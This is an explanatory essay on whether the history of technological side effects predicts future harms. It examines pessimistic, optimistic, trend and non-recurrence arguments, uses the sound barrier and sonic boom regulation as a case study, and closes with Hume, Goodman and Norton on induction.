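# Does the history of technological side effects predict that future technologies will have few serious ones?

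## The question and the four arguments it contains

A technological side effect is an effect of making or using a technology that is not the purpose of doing so. Smoke is a side effect of heating houses with coal, and nausea is a side effect of treating cancer with chemotherapy. Social scientists mostly write about "unintended" or "unanticipated" consequences. Econlib, an online economics library, credits the American sociologist Robert K. Merton with the first full analysis of the idea, in 1936.

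People often draw opposite predictions about future technologies from the record of past side effects. Some expect serious harm to continue because it has been so common. Others expect little trouble because people feared some inventions without good reason and brought some harms under control. A third group expects harm per mile, per tonne or per dose to keep falling because it has fallen in the past. And some writers claim only that past harms need not recur, just as failed attempts at supersonic flight did not show that it was impossible. These arguments have different premises, so evidence for one may not affect another. Some of the disagreement, though, is only about what "side effect", "serious" and "few" mean.

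### Side effects and other harms

A technology can do harm that is not a side effect. When a bomb kills the people it was aimed at, the harm is intended. A driver who steers a car into a crowd is deliberately misusing it, and a car whose brakes fail has malfunctioned. Exhaust fumes are a side effect because a car emits them even when it works properly and is used as intended. The borders between these categories are not perfectly sharp. A collision between two sound cars is probably a side effect, since ordinary driving produces collisions at a fairly steady rate although hardly any driver wants one.

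The distinction matters for forecasting. Foresight Institute's *Limits and Downsides*, a chapter on nanotechnology (building materials and machines at the scale of molecules), covers the side effects of good applications and leaves accidents and abuse to the next chapter. It describes accidents as seemingly manageable and abuse as a far greater problem. A prediction that nanotechnology will have few side effects could therefore be correct without addressing abuse, the greatest danger.

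An effect can be unintended even if it was foreseen. Healy, in *The Unanticipated Consequences of Technology*, illustrates this with a nuclear power plant on a coast. The builders intend to produce electricity. They expect the plant to warm the nearby seawater, though they don't want it to. They know that a major explosion is possible but think it improbable. If a new predator fish evolved in the warmed water and destroyed the existing species, nobody would have anticipated that harm.

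Some side effects of the car are foreseen. Nobody drives in order to make exhaust, but every engineer who designs a petrol engine knows that it will make some. Other side effects may be unexpected at first and expected later. Power door locks are meant to improve safety, but Healy quotes the historian Edward Tenner's estimate that over two decades they helped to triple or quadruple the number of drivers who locked themselves out, at a cost of $400 million a year. The first manufacturers to fit them may not have expected this, but manufacturers who fit them now do, and the lock-outs are a side effect in both cases. Better foresight can therefore prevent harms that take people by surprise, but it does not by itself prevent harms that people expect and accept for the sake of the benefit.

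### What "serious" and "few" can mean

A harmful side effect is serious if it is large in scale, severe for those it reaches, or hard to reverse. Any one of these is enough, and some past harms did not meet all three criteria. Coal smoke was a large-scale harm. Crawford (2020), who writes on the history of industrial progress, recounts that observers likened London in 1659 and Pittsburgh in 1861 to hell on earth. The smoke was largely reversible, though cleaning the air took a long time and required cleaner fuels and electricity. Thalidomide, a sedative that some women took during pregnancy, reached far fewer people, but the damage to the children it malformed was grave and permanent. *Raised in Technophilia* (Yudkowsky, 2008) repeats a count of about 10,000 such children worldwide. The factory system took away weavers' freedom to set their own hours, a milder loss that Crawford considers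 mostly permanent.

Optimists will be tempted to count a side effect as serious only if it has all of these features, and pessimists to count every lasting nuisance, so they could get very different totals from the same history.

"Few" is more ambiguous, because it can mean either that a small share of technologies have serious side effects or that a small number of serious side effects appear each year. Suppose one new technology in ten has a serious side effect and 100 new technologies arrive each year, which makes ten serious side effects a year. If designers halve the rate to one in twenty while the number of new technologies rises to 400 a year, the yearly total doubles to twenty. Technologies would then be safer on average, but more new harms would appear each year, so each side in an argument could cite a true statistic.

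"Few" can also mean "small relative to the benefits", which is the sense that matters to Crawford. He proposes to judge technologies as doctors judge treatments. Chemotherapy causes nausea, but this is no argument against chemotherapy in general, because it saves lives and doctors can treat the nausea with drugs. He asks critics of a technology to count its benefits as well as its harms, and to compare it with the real alternative, which at its introduction was usually the thing it replaced (the horse, in the case of the car). He would also give people time to adjust to a technology before judging it. For example, cities in the 1800s had distinctly higher death rates than the countryside until water and sewage systems improved late in that century and early in the next.

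Crawford's essay is a good corrective to the habit of listing harms and stopping there, but it does not support the idea that side effects are rare. Nearly every advance he discusses had a serious one. He adds that people did not always choose these trade-offs, since weavers could not compete with the power loom and coal polluted the air that everyone shared.

Finally, "few serious side effects" may mean "no catastrophe", where a catastrophe is harm from which a civilisation could not recover. A past record of benefits outweighing harms is weak evidence that none will occur. Crawford's method lets later gains and repairs make up for early damage, but a catastrophe would leave no later period for either.

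### Counting cases

The simplest way to predict the side effects of future technologies from those of past ones is enumerative induction, inferring something about unobserved cases by counting observed ones. For example, every piece of copper tested so far conducts electricity, so the next piece will too. But some past technologies did serious harm and others did not, so counting them gives a proportion instead of a rule.

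To use that proportion, a forecaster needs a reference class, the set of past cases with which to group the new one. The base rate is the share of those cases in which the outcome of interest occurred. A forecaster might group a new pesticide with earlier pesticides, with synthetic chemicals, or with inventions of every sort. The base rate of serious side effects could be high in the first group and low in the last, and a forecaster can't tell from the counts alone which group is right. Philosophers since David Hume have also asked what justifies inferring the future from the past at all.

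### The four arguments

The pessimistic induction runs as follows.

1. Many past technologies had serious side effects.
2. Future technologies will resemble past ones in the respects that produced those side effects.
3. Therefore future technologies will have serious side effects.

People often support it with the "law of unintended consequences", which Econlib defines as the claim that people's actions, especially those of governments, always have effects that nobody anticipated or intended. Even if that is true, it is too weak to support the argument, since an unintended effect may be trivial or welcome. The social critic Ivan Illich went further. According to the encyclopedia article *Unintended Consequences*, he argued in 1973 that technological development past a certain threshold can produce new problems even as it solves old ones. Illich's claim is about how development works, so it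 needs evidence of such a threshold, not just a long list of harms.

The optimistic induction has the same form.

1. People feared serious harm from many past technologies, and the harm either did not come or proved manageable.
2. Future technologies will resemble those technologies in whatever kept the harm small.
3. Therefore future technologies will do little serious harm.

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen has defended both halves of its first premise, the one about false fears and the one about manageable harms. He writes in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023) that every new technology that matters, from electric lighting to the Internet, has set off a moral panic. He grants that many new technologies have led to bad outcomes, often the same technologies that did people the most good. He declares in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that there is "no material problem", whether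 nature or technology created it, that more technology cannot solve. His examples are the Green Revolution (the spread of high-yield crops) against starvation, electric lighting against darkness, heating against cold, air conditioning against heat, the Internet against isolation, and vaccines against pandemics. He also attacks the precautionary principle, roughly the rule that people should guard against a possible harm before it is proven. He thinks it would have prevented nearly all progress since the taming of fire.

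Most entries on the list are hardships that people faced before they had the relevant technology, so they show that technology can solve natural problems. The claim is about problems that technology created, and it needs other evidence. It is also a claim about what people can solve, and a solvable problem may do great damage before people solve it.

In the newsletter essay *Marc Andreessen's Turkey-Optimist Manifesto*, Burton objects that the successes share no mechanism, since the printing press and penicillin have little in common besides the label "technology". This is slightly unfair to Andreessen, who does propose a mechanism: high prices draw entrepreneurs towards unsolved problems. But that mechanism works through buyers and sellers, and the people who breathed the coal smoke were often neither.

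Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and artificial intelligence, accepted the optimistic induction as a young man. In his 2008 essay, he says he grew up believing that scientists and engineers had raised the standard of living while their opponents resisted smallpox vaccination, anaesthesia in childbirth and the steam engine. He thought anyone who said that technology has risks as well as benefits was ignoring the historical record. Then, in 1997 or 1998, he heard fellow enthusiasts say that defence against molecular nanotechnology would be easy. He thought this foolish, because nobody could secure even computer networks, where people control every bit, and weapons had been stronger than defences since 1945. During that dispute he noticed for the first time that the survival of intelligent life from Earth might be at risk. He changed few of his other conclusions at first, and fully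 recognised his mistake only later.

Yudkowsky changed his mind because he thought about how a particular technology would work and saw that his old evidence concerned the loss of individual lives, not the loss of everything. No new disaster had been recorded, and he kept much of the old evidence. In the same essay, he cites an estimate that slow drug approval in the United States prevents 5,000 casualties a year but causes at least 20,000 to 120,000 by holding back useful medicines. A commenter fairly objected that the estimate leaves out the quack remedies that sellers never bring to market because they could not get approval. But even if the estimate is right, it shows only that caution about medicines causes more casualties than it prevents, and nanotechnology could still be dangerous.

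The trend argument starts from a rate of change.

1. Harm per use has been falling.
2. Whatever made it fall will go on working, and will work for new technologies too.
3. Growth in use will not outrun the fall in harm per use.
4. Therefore serious side effects will be few.

People tend to leave out the third premise. Andreessen points out in the manifesto that carbon emissions per person in the United States are lower than they were a hundred years ago. But the climate responds to total emissions, which have risen because the population has roughly tripled while emissions per person have fallen by much less than two thirds.

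Last comes the non-recurrence argument.

1. Past harms had particular causes.
2. People can come to understand those causes and remove them.
3. Therefore past harms need not recur.

The engineer Eric Drexler, a pioneer of the idea of molecular nanotechnology, makes a similar argument in an article for the Oxford Martin School. He says that expectations for this century tacitly assume that industrial-era technologies will continue to dominate material production and drive the conflict between economic growth, limited resources and the climate. He thinks physics and engineering allow an alternative. If he is right, forecasters cannot simply project the last century's pollution onto this one.

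### Which arguments conflict

The pessimistic and optimistic inductions contradict each other only when both sides use "few" in the same sense. Crawford can expect both that new technologies will have serious side effects and that the benefits will outweigh them. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus makes a related point in *Anyone catch Marc Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist" Manifesto?*. He calls himself a techno-optimist and says that long-term optimism means working on the risks rather than ignoring them.

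The trend argument supports the optimistic induction but also weakens it. A falling rate of harm implies that the rate used to be higher, so defenders of the trend argument have to concede that many of the old fears had some basis. They can also accept the pessimist's conclusion for any period in which use grows faster than safety improves.

The non-recurrence argument is compatible with both inductions but weakens both, because each assumes that future technologies will resemble past ones in the relevant respects. The pessimist can't assume this if people can remove the causes of past harms, and neither can the optimist if the causes that kept those harms small can also disappear. Anyone who rejects the pessimistic induction because "the past does not bind the future" must therefore reject the optimistic one too.

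Even if harms need not recur, it doesn't follow that they will be few. People who can remove a cause of harm may choose not to, because removing it is expensive or because the harm falls on someone else. Removing old harms also doesn't limit new ones. Crawford describes how farmers who grew crops more densely wore out the soil and attracted pests. The remedies included artificial fertilisers and pesticides, which had drawbacks of their own. Foresight Institute's *Policy and Prospects* says that nanotechnology makes a mid-century world heavily polluted by old-style industry very unlikely, but might also let people build weapons as devastating as a nuclear war. Such weapons would be an intended harm rather than a side effect, but they too show that the total danger may grow even when an old danger goes away.

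## The sound barrier analogy

People sometimes illustrate the non-recurrence argument with supersonic flight. Before October 1947 nobody had flown an aeroplane faster than sound, and pilots had died after getting too close to that speed. It is unclear who first made the comparison. Aeronautical history partly supports it, but supersonic flight also has a side effect, the sonic boom, which engineers are still trying to remove.

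### Why aeroplanes got into trouble near the speed of sound

An aircraft's Mach number, M, is its speed divided by the speed of sound in the surrounding air. Mach 1 is about 760 miles per hour at sea level and about 660 in the cold air above 40,000 feet. Until the Second World War, designers assumed that air kept a constant density as it flowed past an aeroplane. This was reasonable up to about 350 miles per hour, but at higher speeds the air compresses appreciably.

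The trouble starts before the aeroplane reaches Mach 1, because air speeds up as it passes over the top of a wing and part of the flow becomes supersonic first. Anderson's *Research in Supersonic Flight and the Breaking of the Sound Barrier* puts this at about Mach 0.87 for the Bell X-1, the rocket plane that eventually flew faster than sound. A shock wave thinner than a sheet of paper forms at the back of the supersonic pocket. Pressure and temperature jump across it, which makes the air next to the wing break away from the surface. The wing then loses lift, and its drag rises steeply.

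Researchers took about fifteen years to work this out. In 1918 Frank Caldwell and Elisha Fales, who worked for the US Army, built a high-speed wind tunnel to study propellers, because propeller tips could exceed the speed of sound even on aeroplanes that flew at less than 125 miles per hour. The lift of one of their wing sections dropped sharply at 350 miles per hour. They found that thinner sections could go faster before this happened, but did not know why. In the 1920s Lyman Briggs and Hugh Dryden, with support from the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA, the predecessor of NASA), measured the pressure over small models and painted oil on them, and saw that the flow was separating from the surface. In 1934 John Stack and Eastman Jacobs of the NACA photographed the shock wave with an optical system that makes differences in air density visible. The NACA's best theorist dismissed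 it as an optical illusion, because the air in the tunnel was moving slower than sound.

The word "barrier" dates from the following year. According to Anderson, the British aerodynamicist W. F. Hilton showed a journalist a graph of drag and remarked that resistance shot up "like a barrier against higher speed" near the speed of sound. The next morning's newspapers wrote of "the sound barrier", and many people came to believe that no aeroplane could ever pass it. Most engineers knew this was false, but they were unsure how far the drag would rise, and the engines of the day were weak.

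Aeroplanes soon became fast enough to run into the problem in service. In November 1941 the test pilot Ralph Virden died when he could not pull a Lockheed P-38 fighter out of a dive. Other P-38 pilots found that above a certain speed their controls felt locked and the dive steepened by itself. Stack worked out that when shock waves reduced the wing's lift, the air behind the wing flowed downwards less strongly and met the tail at a different angle. This made the tail rise and pushed the nose further down. Stack's remedy was a flap under the wing that preserved its lift. In September 1946 the British test pilot Geoffrey de Havilland Jr died when his DH 108, an experimental jet with no horizontal tail, broke up at high speed over the Thames Estuary.

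Stack had meanwhile been pressing for an aeroplane built purely for research. Wind tunnels were of little use near Mach 1, because the flow broke down once a model was in the tunnel. So the NACA's engineers dropped wings on bomb-shaped bodies from a B-29 bomber, mounted a small wing on top of a fighter's wing and put the fighter into a dive, and fired other wings on rockets. Bell Aircraft used the results to design the X-1. On 14 October 1947 a B-29 released the X-1 with Chuck Yeager at the controls, and he reached Mach 1.06 at 43,000 feet. The flight was smooth, without the violent shaking or loss of control that some engineers had feared.

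The X-1 broke the sound barrier partly because of its tail. On most aeroplanes of the time, the pilot raised or lowered the nose with the elevator, a hinged flap on the back of a fixed horizontal tail. Near Mach 1, a shock wave on the tail could leave the elevator with almost no effect. In the X-1, Yeager could instead tilt the entire horizontal tail. *Selected Examples of NACA/NASA Supersonic Flight Research* (Saltzman and Ayers, 1995) discusses this "all-movable" stabilizer in its history of the barriers to supersonic flight. The NACA also proposed making the X-1's horizontal tail thinner (SpaceRef, *High-speed heritage*), which fits what Caldwell and Fales had found about thin sections.

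People who knew about guns knew that some objects could travel faster than sound. The physicist Ernst Mach published a photograph of a supersonic bullet and its shock waves in 1887. By 1943 German V-2 rockets had also passed Mach 1 and stayed in one piece, according to ETHW's *Inception of the Experimental Research Airplane Program*, a chapter on an engineering history site. By then engineers were asking narrower questions, such as whether a piloted aeroplane would hold together and remain controllable, and whether any engine could overcome the drag.

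### A formula that goes to infinity

The theory of the 1920s gave the barrier a misleading air of mathematical necessity. Ludwig Prandtl in Germany and Hermann Glauert in Britain had each found a simple way to correct low-speed calculations for the compression of the air. They multiplied a wing's lift coefficient at low speed (its lift after allowing for speed, air density and wing area) by

1/√(1 − M²)

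The factor is 1.25 at M = 0.6, 2.29 at M = 0.9 and 7.09 at M = 0.99. It grows without limit as the aircraft approaches the speed of sound, because the formula divides by zero at M = 1.

The infinity comes from an approximation. In the full equations for the flow, the disturbance that a wing causes also changes how the air responds to that disturbance. Prandtl and Glauert assumed a thin wing that disturbs the air only slightly, and left out the terms in which one small disturbance multiplies another. For a flow in two dimensions, this leaves

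(1 − M²) φ_xx + φ_yy = 0

Here φ is a function whose slopes give the extra velocity that the wing adds to the air, x runs along the stream and y across it, and the subscripts mark second derivatives. Stretching the x axis by 1/√(1 − M²) turns the equation into the one for air of constant density, and the correction factor comes from that stretching.

The small terms can be safely left out only if they are small compared with the terms that remain. Suppose a wing changes the speed of the air by 5 per cent. At M = 0.6, the coefficient 1 − M² is 0.64, and the most important omitted term would change it by only about 0.04. At M = 0.99, the coefficient is 0.02, and the omitted term would change it by about 0.12, six times the coefficient itself. The approximation therefore breaks down before Mach 1. At Mach 1 it predicts an infinite disturbance, which contradicts its assumption that the disturbance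 is tiny.

Near Mach 1 the formula predicts ever more lift, but real wings lose lift when the shock wave forms. Stack noticed in 1933 that his measurements agreed with the theory only below the speed at which the flow broke down. The Swiss engineer Jakob Ackeret had a similar approximation for speeds above Mach 1, based on √(M² − 1), and it too goes to infinity as M falls to 1. Engineers thus had usable theories for lower and higher speeds, but none for the range between roughly Mach 0.8 and 1.2. Anderson notes that researchers could not solve the equations for this range until the 1970s, when they did so numerically on supercomputers, more than twenty years after Yeager had flown through it.

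### The analogy premise by premise

As an argument about technological harm, the analogy runs as follows.

1. Pilots repeatedly lost control of their aircraft near the speed of sound.
2. Those failures had a physical cause, which researchers identified.
3. The cause depended on the design of the aircraft, and engineers could change the design.
4. Therefore the failures did not predict that later designs would fail.
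5. The harms of past technologies also had causes that people can identify and remove.
6. Therefore those harms do not predict that later technologies will do harm.

The history supports the second and third premises well. The first is true but easy to exaggerate, because hardly any of the failures were attempts at supersonic flight. The P-38 was a propeller-driven fighter whose pilots accidentally reached dangerous speeds during dives. The X-1, the first successful supersonic aeroplane, was designed for those speeds, so planes like the P-38 were a poor reference class for it. Its engineers used a better one when they copied the shape of a .50-calibre bullet.

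A record of failure is still a good guide for as long as the cause of the failures remains. Until Stack added his flap, anyone who put a P-38 into a fast enough dive could expect to lose control, as earlier pilots had. The fourth step therefore holds only for designs that remove the cause, and someone who applies the analogy to a new technology has to show that its designers have made the corresponding change.

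The argument depends mostly on the fifth premise, which aeronautical history can't establish. If the premise means that all past harms had removable causes, its defender has to examine the harms one by one. If it means that some did, it is surely true, but it implies only that some past harms need not recur. That is the claim of the non-recurrence argument, and it is much weaker than the sixth step.

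### Limits of technology and laws of nature

The analogy also assumes that technological harms are more like the sound barrier than like a law of nature. Eric Drexler, Chris Peterson and Gayle Pergamit, who wrote the Foresight Institute chapter on the limits of nanotechnology, observe that people have often mistaken the limits of their technology for the limits of the possible. Learned men dismissed heavier-than-air flight and, later, flight to the Moon. But they add that physical limits are real and that scientists are probably right about where some of them lie. They think it is a good bet that nobody will ever build a faster-than-light spacecraft, an antigravity machine or a cable twice as strong as diamond.

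The speed of light makes an instructive contrast, because its formula looks almost the same. In Einstein's theory of relativity, the energy needed to bring an object of mass m to speed v is

mc² × (1/√(1 − v²/c²) − 1)

where c is the speed of light. The square root is the one in the Prandtl–Glauert factor with v/c in place of M, so it too gives 1.25 at six tenths of the limiting speed and 7.09 at 99 hundredths. This time the infinity does not come from leaving out small terms. It follows from the full theory, which physicists have tested in accelerators that bring electrons extremely close to the speed of light and never past it. Mach's bullet had no counterpart here. An engineer who saw only the two formulas could not tell which speed was the real limit, and would have to know how each was derived and whether anything had ever gone faster.

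A tally of failures is no more informative by itself. Inventors failed for centuries to build both perpetual-motion machines and aeroplanes. In 1775 the French Academy of Sciences announced that it would no longer examine designs for perpetual motion. It was right, although it was relying largely on experience and an incomplete mechanics, since physicists did not formulate the conservation of energy until the following century. If it had rejected flying machines because of their long run of failures, it would have been wrong. People who cite the sound barrier have picked a case in which the failures ended, and someone arguing the opposite could pick perpetual motion.

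Some side effects do follow from physical laws. Healy gives the example of a nuclear plant that warms the sea. The plant must give off heat because the second law of thermodynamics prevents any heat engine from turning all its heat into work. Its builders can send the heat somewhere less harmful, or people can generate electricity without a heat engine. But nobody will design a steam-driven nuclear plant that gives off no waste heat, however well engineers understand the cause.

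### Possibility, probability and time

Yeager's flight settled within minutes whether an aeroplane could fly faster than sound. The sceptics had made a universal claim, that no aeroplane could do it, and one counterexample refuted it. With side effects, the optimist makes the universal claim, that a technology will have no serious ones. A thousand harmless uses don't prove this, because the harm might need more users or more time to appear, so people who doubt that a technology is safe may have to wait decades for an answer. Side effects are also often less obvious than a failed flight, which everyone present can see.

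The case also provides little evidence about probability. It is one example, and people chose it because it turned out well. Even a hundred such examples would not show what share of harms people will manage to remove, unless we also counted the barriers people failed to break.

The strength of the claim "we can remove the cause" depends on what people know when they make it. In 1920, when the NACA published the measurements of Caldwell and Fales, nobody could explain the loss of lift, so a confident claim that engineers would overcome it would have been partly a guess. It would have been a reasonable guess, because bullets already flew faster than sound and thinner wings offered a partial remedy. By 1935 the cause was clear, and the claim had much better support. Even so, the X-1 did not fly faster than sound for another twelve years, and in the meantime Lockheed consulted several experts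 about the P-38 before Stack found the right diagnosis. The claim is weakest for harms that nobody has noticed yet, and any forecast about future technologies has to allow for some of those.

Something that has been safe can also become dangerous when conditions change. In *Don't Worry*, Anders Sandberg discusses a 1940 magazine article that reassured readers about nuclear chain reactions. French physicists had started a chain reaction in uranium and watched it die out, because the neutrons moved too fast to split many more atoms. They cautioned that the reaction might die out only under the conditions of their experiment, but according to the article, most scientists thought it very likely that such reactions would die out in general. Engineers then changed the conditions, making a reactor by slowing the neutrons and a bomb by using a material that fast neutrons can split.

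Sandberg's lesson is that strong evidence from known conditions does not automatically apply beyond them. It may apply if nobody can change the conditions, or if the result varies smoothly enough to extrapolate. Neither was true of supersonic flight or uranium. In supersonic flight, engineers could change the wing, the tail and the engine, and the steep rise in drag below Mach 1 did not continue indefinitely above it. The uranium bomb was an intended harm rather than a side effect, but the inference is the same.

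### The sonic boom

Yeager's flight also produced a sonic boom that carried across the Californian desert. The X-1's designers had dealt with what shock waves did to the aeroplane, but the waves still formed and reached the ground. *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026), a proposed rule from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil aviation in the United States, describes how this happens. Shock waves form along the whole length of the aircraft. As they spread, they merge into two, one from the nose and one from the tail, and people below hear them as a loud crack or a clap of thunder. Mach's 1887 photograph of a bullet had already shown a bow wave and a tail wave, so engineers could foresee this side effect.

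A sonic boom doesn't occur only when an aircraft passes Mach 1. It follows the aircraft throughout its supersonic flight and reaches everyone in a strip that one critic in 1970 estimated at 40 to 60 miles wide. Popular Science's *Supersonic jets want a comeback. But can Americans stand the boom?* puts the pressure rise from a jet like Concorde, the Anglo-French supersonic airliner, at about 0.014 pounds per square inch. That is about a thousandth of normal air pressure but fifteen times the pulse of the bass at a loud concert, and it arrives without warning.

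In 1964 the FAA tested public reaction to sonic booms by exposing Oklahoma City to eight a day for six months, starting at seven in the morning. It received more than 12,000 calls, mostly complaints, and more than 5,000 claims for damage such as broken windows and cracked walls. In a University of Chicago survey, 94 per cent of residents reported rattling walls and windows. The share who said they could live with eight booms a day indefinitely fell from 91 per cent at the start to 73 per cent at the end, while the share who were more than a little annoyed rose from 37 to 56 per cent. The FAA still treated the final 73 per cent as vindication. If the trial had stopped after the first round of interviews, the booms would have looked far more acceptable than they proved to be.

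The physicist William Shurcliff founded a citizens' league against the sonic boom in 1967. Environmental groups joined the opposition, as did economists who doubted that a supersonic airliner would ever pay for itself. Congress stopped funding the American airliner in 1971, and in 1973 the FAA banned civil supersonic flight over land without special permission. It said it did so because researchers could not identify an acceptable level of exposure to booms. The FAA said at the time that it wanted to stop booms rather than supersonic speed itself, and that aircraft might one day fly supersonically without a boom reaching the ground. Concorde entered service in 1976 and flew mostly over oceans because of the ban.

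By the definition used here, a sonic boom across a continent would probably have been a serious side effect because of its scale, though most people would have found it mild and brief. The ban prevented the harm by stopping the flights, whereas the analogy is meant to show that we can remove the harm and keep the technology.

### Designing the boom out

Engineers are now trying the second kind of solution in two ways. One is to shape the aircraft so that its shock waves do not merge. NASA's experimental X-59 is about 30 metres long and only 9 metres wide, and its nose takes up nearly a third of its length. The engine sits on top to keep the underside smooth. Antena 3's *Supersonicul „silențios” al NASA traversează pentru prima dată SUA* (2026), a Romanian news report, reports a design figure of about 75 decibels on the ground, roughly the sound of a car door closing.

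The X-59 first flew in October 2025. It passed Mach 1 on 5 June 2026 (Hatfield, *NASA's X-59 Aircraft Flies Supersonic for First Time*, 2026), and a week later it reached its intended cruising speed and altitude of Mach 1.4 and 55,000 feet. By early November it had flown more than 40 times, but NASA had still not measured its sound on the ground. dpa-AFX's *NASA's Quiet Supersonic Plane Builds Momentum Through 25th Flight* explains that a second aircraft had accompanied it on every test up to that point, and the escort's sonic booms drowned out any noise the X-59 made. The X-59 had quickly shown that it could fly supersonically, but the claim that it does so quietly still rested on models. After measuring the sound, NASA plans to fly the X-59 over towns and ask residents what they think.

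The other method, Mach cutoff, works because sound travels faster in the warm air near the ground than in the cold air at cruising height, which bends a shock wave as it descends. If the aircraft flies slowly enough, the shock turns back upwards before it reaches the ground. The aircraft must fly roughly slower than the speed of sound in the warmest air beneath it. Since the speed of sound is 760 miles per hour at sea level and 660 at altitude, that allows about Mach 1.15 in still air, compared with Concorde's Mach 2. This kind of "boomless" flight gives up most of Concorde's extra speed. It also does nothing about the exhaust, which atmospheric scientists in Shurcliff's day feared would damage the ozone layer.

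There is some evidence that it works. In February 2025 Boom Supersonic flew its XB-1 demonstrator faster than sound while keeping the pressure on the ground below the limit the FAA later proposed, according to Free Times' *FAA Moves to Lift 53-Year-Old Ban on Supersonic Flights Over Land* (2026). But a test flight by one small aircraft doesn't show that a fleet of airliners could do the same across the country in all weathers. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) notes that the FAA based its limit largely on collected data and on manufacturers' statements, some of which indicate only that such operations "may be possible".

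American rules have begun to follow these developments. An executive order of June 2025 required the FAA to repeal the ban by 3 December that year, according to National Law Review's *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026). The FAA missed that date and signed a proposal on 30 June 2026. The proposal would replace the speed limit with a limit on the boom, which could raise the pressure at the ground by no more than 0.11 pounds per square foot. Concorde's boom raised it by about 2 pounds per square foot, some eighteen times as much. An operator would have to show by measurement, modelling or another approved method that its flights stay below the limit, but would not then need permission for each flight.

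The proposal covers only cruising flight. The FAA still has to write rules on noise at take-off and landing, and the executive order gives it until June 2027 to settle the final noise standards. The House of Representatives passed a bill in March 2026 that would require the FAA to allow overland flights that produce no boom at the surface, but the Senate had not acted on it by August. The 1973 ban remained in force in early November 2026. Popular Science objects that the FAA proposed to lift it before anyone had tested how communities respond to the new aircraft. The objection is stronger against quiet designs like the X-59 than against flights whose booms never reach the ground, as long as operators can keep the booms from reaching it in changeable weather. Only the people underneath can say whether a thump is quiet enough, and in Oklahoma City their answers changed over six months.

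## When a past pattern supports a prediction

In 1739 the Scottish philosopher David Hume asked what justifies expecting the future to resemble the past. His problem applies equally to every argument from the history of technology, so raising it against one of them doesn't show that another is better.

### Hume's problem

In one of Hume's examples, people infer that the next loaf of bread will nourish them because bread that looks like it has always done so. In Henderson's account of the argument in *The Problem of Induction*, this inference presupposes a "Uniformity Principle", that unobserved cases resemble observed ones. Hume thought there were only two ways to argue for this principle. Demonstrative reasoning, the kind used in mathematics, establishes only what nobody can deny without contradiction, and we can suppose without contradiction that nature will change and the next loaf will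 be poisonous. Reasoning from experience would have to start from the fact that nature has been uniform so far, and inferring that it will stay uniform already assumes the principle. Hume concluded that no chain of reasoning supports the inference from past loaves to the next one.

Hume thought people infer the future from the past out of custom, a habit of mind they cannot help, and he did not ask them to stop. Philosophers have since proposed many solutions to the problem of justifying these inferences, and a significant number think it has no solution.

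If Hume's argument shows that past patterns never support predictions, it undermines pessimistic predictions based on past pollution as well as optimistic ones based on false alarms or falling accident rates. It also undermines the argument that failures won't recur once engineers remove their causes, because the engineers must still assume that causes will work in the future as they did in tests. Everyone in this dispute relies on some inductions. They disagree about which ones are good, and Hume's argument gives them no way to rank them.

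### Green and grue

The American philosopher Nelson Goodman thought the real problem was ranking past patterns by how well they support predictions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* notes that observing that a piece of copper conducts electricity supports the claim that all copper does, but observing that a man in a certain room is a third son does not support the claim that all the men in the room are. The two inferences have the same form, so the difference must lie in the properties they mention.

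Goodman invented the word "grue" to show how hard it is to say which properties are suitable for prediction. Pick some future date t. A thing is grue if it is examined before t and is green, or is not examined before t and is blue. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. If evidence is only a count of instances, the record supports "all emeralds are grue" exactly as well as "all emeralds are green". But the two hypotheses disagree about any emerald first examined after t, since a grue one would be blue.

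Goodman argued that "grue" cannot be ruled out just because its definition mentions a date. He introduced a second word, "bleen", which swaps the colours. In a language that has "grue" and "bleen" as its basic words, the definition of "green" needs a date: a thing is green if someone examines it before t and it is grue, or if nobody does and it is bleen. Neither language is logically better than the other. Goodman called the predicates that support induction "projectible", and proposed that they are the entrenched ones, which people have often used in past predictions.

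The same trick works on technologies. Call a technology "tamish" if it is introduced before 2040 and its harms prove manageable, or if it is introduced later and its harms do not. Even if every technology so far had been manageable, every one would also have been tamish. Extending the first pattern predicts that the harms of a technology introduced in 2041 will be manageable, while extending the second predicts that they won't. The tamish pattern is no reason to worry about later technologies, and a date alone is no better a reason to think that "this time is different". Someone who makes that claim has to name a property that new technologies have and old ones lacked, and explain why it matters.

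Entrenchment doesn't help much in finding such properties. "Technology" is thoroughly entrenched because people have generalised about it for a long time, but it is not a good guide to harm. A newer, less familiar category may be far better, such as chemicals that last a long time in the environment. Hardly anyone grouped chemicals that way in 1930.

### Facts that license an induction

The philosopher John Norton's *A Material Theory of Induction* (2003) begins with two inferences: some samples of the element bismuth melt at 271°C, so all do; and some samples of wax melt at 91°C, so all do. Chemistry textbooks rely on inferences like the first after measuring only a few samples, but the second is fragile.

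Norton explains this by the chemistry. Samples of an element generally have the same physical properties, which justifies the inference about bismuth, although there are exceptions such as sulphur, which comes in several forms with different melting points. "Wax" is a name for various mixtures of hydrocarbons, so no similar fact justifies the inference about wax. He thinks that all good inductions are justified in this way, by facts about their own subject. A universal rule such as "nature is uniform" can't replace those facts, because the world is uniform in only a few respects, and listing them means stating particular facts again.

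Norton believes that this also dissolves Hume's problem, since Hume's critics and defenders have been trying to justify a universal rule that doesn't exist. A common objection is that the facts licensing an induction need support from earlier inductions, which in turn need further facts. Norton replies in *The Large-Scale Structure of Inductive Inference* that tracing this support backwards leads to ordinary scientific results that support each other, not to ever more general principles. Scientists can also adopt a hypothesis provisionally and look for its support afterwards. This may not persuade a determined sceptic, but the parties to a dispute about technology all accept ordinary science already.

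*The Facts of the Matter*, a discussion of Norton's theory, objects that the main controversies between theories of induction are about its proper standards and aims rather than about facts. The objection has some merit. Two chemists might agree on every fact about a compound but disagree about whether the evidence of its safety is good enough, because one of them worries more about missing a hazard than about raising a false alarm. But many disputes about past and future technologies are not yet about standards, because people cite a record of harm or safety without saying what fact connects it to the next case.

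### The chicken and the turkey

A long, perfectly regular record can still be a bad guide to the future. In a 1912 book, Bertrand Russell described a chicken whose owner feeds it every day of its life and finally wrings its neck. *Principle of induction*, an extract from that book, describes science as a search for laws that have no known exceptions. The chicken's rule, "the man brings food", was never a law of that kind. Nassim Taleb later retold the story with a turkey that a butcher feeds for a thousand days before Thanksgiving. The turkey grows more confident with every meal, so it is most confident when it is in the most danger. The title of Burton's essay against Andreessen refers to this turkey.

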